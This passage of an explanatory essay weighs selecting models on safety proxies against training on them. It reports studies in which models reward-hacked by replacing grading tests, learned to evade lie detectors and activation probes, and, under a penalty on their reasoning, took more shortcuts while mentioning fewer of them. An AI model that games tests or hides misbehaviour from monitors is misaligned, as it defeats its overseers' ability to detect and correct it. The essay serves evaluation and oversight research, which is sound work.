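| Settings | Models | Aligned | Passing | Aligned share of those passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
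| Vague answers | 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| All others | 900 | 90 | 81 | 100% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 50% |

Random resampling still gives a 50 percent chance that the selected model is aligned. But a guided search would concentrate its trials on the vague models, because 99 percent of them pass, compared with 9 percent of the others. The model it selects would then have a 9 percent chance of being aligned, slightly lower than that of a model picked without any test.

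Guiding the search can also help if the test's mistakes are scattered at random and aligned models are concentrated in one region, because the search then moves to that region. In a region where half the models are aligned, a model that passes has a 90 percent chance of being aligned. A guided search therefore favours whatever makes models pass, and someone has to look at the leading configurations to find out what that is.

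The trials may also share causes and fail together. In tuning, a hundred configurations often start from the same base model and the same data. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea on the list produces an aligned model and a 90 percent chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50 percent. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 percent, because an early failure suggests that no idea works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1 percent. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will get a passing model in either case, so their overall chance of getting an aligned one is no better than 10 percent. Real trials lie somewhere between this case and full independence. The number of failures is therefore evidence about the winner, and a team that reports only the winner leaves it out.

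Training on a proxy can raise the base rate of aligned models, which is the best argument against a general rule to select on proxies and never train on them. Suppose training on the test makes every model pass, so the test no longer separates good models from bad, but also raises the aligned share from 10 to 60 percent. The developers would do better than with resampling, but they would do worse if the share rose only to 20 percent. Training on the test does better than resampling when it raises the odds of alignment by a larger factor than it lowers the test's likelihood ratio, and neither factor is known in advance.

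If the developers can afford only three runs, the chance that at least one model passes is 1 − 0.82³, or 45 percent. Otherwise, they would have to deploy a model that failed or raise more money. Hyperparameter trials usually cost much less than these runs, so resampling is more realistic in tuning than in training a very large model.

Some experiments have found that training against a detector works. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes one in which FAR, an AI safety research group, rewarded a model for deceiving people when a lie detector didn't notice. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, the model learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 percent, the model became mostly honest, lying less than 25 percent of the time. MacDermott's third premise therefore fails for some detectors. The essay concludes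 that developers should probably train on some proxies and keep others for evaluation, because a proxy is much less informative once a model has trained on it.

### What happened in a Gemini training run

Google has published a case of accidentally training on a metric. In some training tasks, a model can earn its reward by a shortcut, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the case, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

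| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the problem, although shortcuts had become more common. If their number rose by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. The number of words about shortcuts fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

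In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. Google analyzed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect in a full training run is unknown.

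OpenAI had similar accidents with less apparent damage. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company graded written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the reasoning reveals misbehavior, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier research on whether such grading makes reasoning less revealing as inconsistent.

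A framework by Kaufmann and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, may explain the difference. It divides the reward into a part for the final output and a part for the reasoning, and predicts trouble when the two conflict. They conflicted in Google's run because the model could still earn reward for its output by taking a shortcut, but lost reward for writing about it. The model therefore did best by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Rewarding clear reasoning would not create that conflict.

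The loss matters because written reasoning is very useful evidence. OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected shortcuts much better than one with access only to its actions and outputs. When OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, the model learned to take shortcuts without making them obvious in that reasoning. The monitor had no access to the model's actions, so hiding the reasoning was easier than giving up the shortcut.

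### Discarding answers or penalizing them

The closest experimental comparison of selection and training is in *Steering RL Training*, which used the same detector in two ways within a single training run. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests that graded its code. Without any countermeasure, the trained model exploited the loophole 79 percent of the time. One countermeasure subtracted reward from every answer the detector flagged, and the other left flagged answers out of the update, so the model learned nothing from them.

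With a perfect detector, penalizing exploits kept the exploit rate at about zero, and discarding them kept it at 0.9 percent. Discarding was slightly worse because the detector did not count answers that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem. Those answers stayed in the training data and kept encouraging tampering. With less accurate detectors, penalties still prevented more exploits than discarding, but they did more damage to the model's programming ability.

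*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the comparison with more runs and realistic detectors. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. When flagged answers were penalized, models learned to shift that activity so that the probe no longer flagged them. Discarding flagged answers prevented this completely, but the models still found exploits that the probe had missed from the start. When the detector was a language model, discarding brought no benefit.

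These results partly support MacDermott's distinction. Discarding answers did not teach the models new ways past the probe, but it let them drift into blind spots the probe already had. Discarding is also much more intense selection than hyperparameter tuning. Each run had 400 steps with 256 answers per step, and the surviving answers changed the weights at every step.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors whose mistakes were random. At 70 or 90 percent accuracy, these did as well as or better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. The reward arithmetic shows why. A correct solution earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. With a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, exploiting the loophole earned on average

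0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points.

An honest attempt succeeded about 35 percent of the time and drew a mistaken penalty 10 percent of the time, so it earned

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

Honest behaviour was rewarded more than exploits as long as the detector caught more than 75 percent of them. If the detector's mistakes are random, the model can't learn to predict them, so the detection rate stays at 90 percent. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can learn it, and exploits are rewarded more once the detection rate drops below 75 percent. A test's accuracy on a fixed set of examples, measured before the search, is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be during optimization.

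### Where tuning falls between the two

Hyperparameter tuning falls between random resampling and gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce a loss. Where it falls depends on how many trials it runs, how much freedom the settings give it and how much information it gains from each trial.

The effect of the number of trials is possible to calculate for random search. Choosing the best of n random candidates makes the winner's distribution differ from that of a random candidate by

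ln n − (n − 1)/n

nats, a unit of distance between probability distributions. That is 2.9 nats for 50 trials and 5.9 for 1,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the same unit to compare choosing the best of n answers with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. On tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Selection would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to get that far. The comparison with tuning is only rough, because it counts distance between configurations in one case and between answers in the other, but it suggests that a random search with 100 trials applies little pressure.

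Selection pressure grows slowly with the number of trials, since each extra nat requires nearly three times as many trials. A guided search increases it faster because it concentrates trials in regions where earlier ones scored well.

How much the settings can encode probably matters more. A search over a learning rate, a batch size and a weight penalty cannot encode which prompts are in the test. It can still find a flaw in the metric that one of those settings happens to exploit, as when strong regularization narrows a fairness gap by making predictions less informative. A system prompt can contain special rules for the kinds of cases in the test, and a program around the model can contain even more.

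The information the search gets from each trial is just as important. A method that receives one number per trial learns only that a configuration did badly. The coding agent in Mukherjee and Tanjim's system reads records of the failures themselves, so it can write changes that target those cases. This makes the search much more efficient, but also more like gradient descent, which uses the error on every training example. A team using such an agent should assume that the metric is partly a training signal and test the result accordingly. One precaution is to show the agent some of the search examples in full and only the total score on the rest.

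### Scoring the winner with measures the search never used

A practical test is to score both the default and the chosen configuration with prompts, judges and metrics that played no part in the search, and compare the two gains. Suppose a team tried 100 configurations of a chatbot's system prompt and filter, to minimize attack success on 200 disguised prompts as scored by one automatic judge. (The numbers are invented.)

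| Measured on | Default | Chosen | Harmful answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's 200 prompts, same judge | 40% | 18% | 55% |
| 1,000 new prompts of the same kind, same judge | 41% | 24% | 41% |
| 1,000 prompts using other attacks, human graders | 46% | 38% | 17% |

The last column is the reduction divided by the default's rate, which makes rows with different starting points comparable. The difference between the first two rows is mostly due to luck in the search. The difference between the second and third is improvement that applies only to one kind of prompt or one judge. The new configuration gives about a sixth fewer harmful answers than the default to attacks it was not tuned on, less than a third of the reduction measured during the search.

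The remaining 8-point gain has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points each way, so it is probably real. With 300 prompts, the margin would be about 8 points, and the team couldn't tell the gain from zero. The team can find out whether the prompts or the judge caused the shortfall by having the automatic judge score the human-graded answers too.

Some of the gain may also come from refusing more often. If refusals of harmless requests rose from 6 to 12 percent, the chosen configuration answers about 6 percent fewer harmless requests than the default. If the default had refused that share of all the requests it answered, picked at random, harmful answers would have fallen from 46 to 43 percent. So about 3 of the 8 points could come from extra refusals alone, without better judgment about which requests are harmful.

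The held-out measures should fail in different ways from the tuned one, and a second automatic judge may not be different enough. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent as the model learned to evade it, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. Human graders, a check on what the system actually did, or a different type of attack are safer choices.

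Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied a test of this kind to a guided search. For each of ten problems, such as deception or giving in to jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to fine-tune a small open model. An evaluator scored each trained model on three to five safety benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

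(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A benchmark that went from 0.60 to 0.80 would count as 0.5. The evaluator combined these values across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability. The agents saw their scores but never the test examples.

The researchers then picked among the leading methods using a hidden benchmark, and ran a final test with Petri, a tool that probes a model in open-ended conversations and that they had not used at any stage of selection. On the hidden benchmark, the top method from the search beat the untuned model on all ten problems. Under Petri, the selected method was safer than the untuned model for almost every problem and conversation length, and Petri scores improved as scores on the search benchmarks rose. This is good evidence that a guided search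 on safety metrics can change behavior. Because the comparison is with an untuned model, it shows that the search helped but not how much of the measured gain carried over. Each search scored roughly 150 methods, and the researchers acknowledge that this inflates the top method's benchmark score.

A search on only one benchmark gave a result that did not generalize, which is a reason to use several objectives in safety tuning. A shortcut that satisfies one benchmark is less likely to satisfy four from different sources, provided the search does not let a large gain on one offset failure on another.

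The same test works for fairness. A lender that tuned for a small gap in approval rates between men and women could check the gap in true positive rates and the gaps between age groups, then repeat all of these checks on applicants from a later year. It should also compare error rates. If approval rates converge but good borrowers in one group are still refused more often, the search has improved the score without fixing the problem a rejected applicant would care about.

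Like a test set, a held-out measure is no longer an independent check once the team uses its result to pick a different configuration. It therefore helps to decide beforehand how much of the gain on the selected metric must carry over to the held-out measure, and to keep at least one other measure unused for a second attempt.
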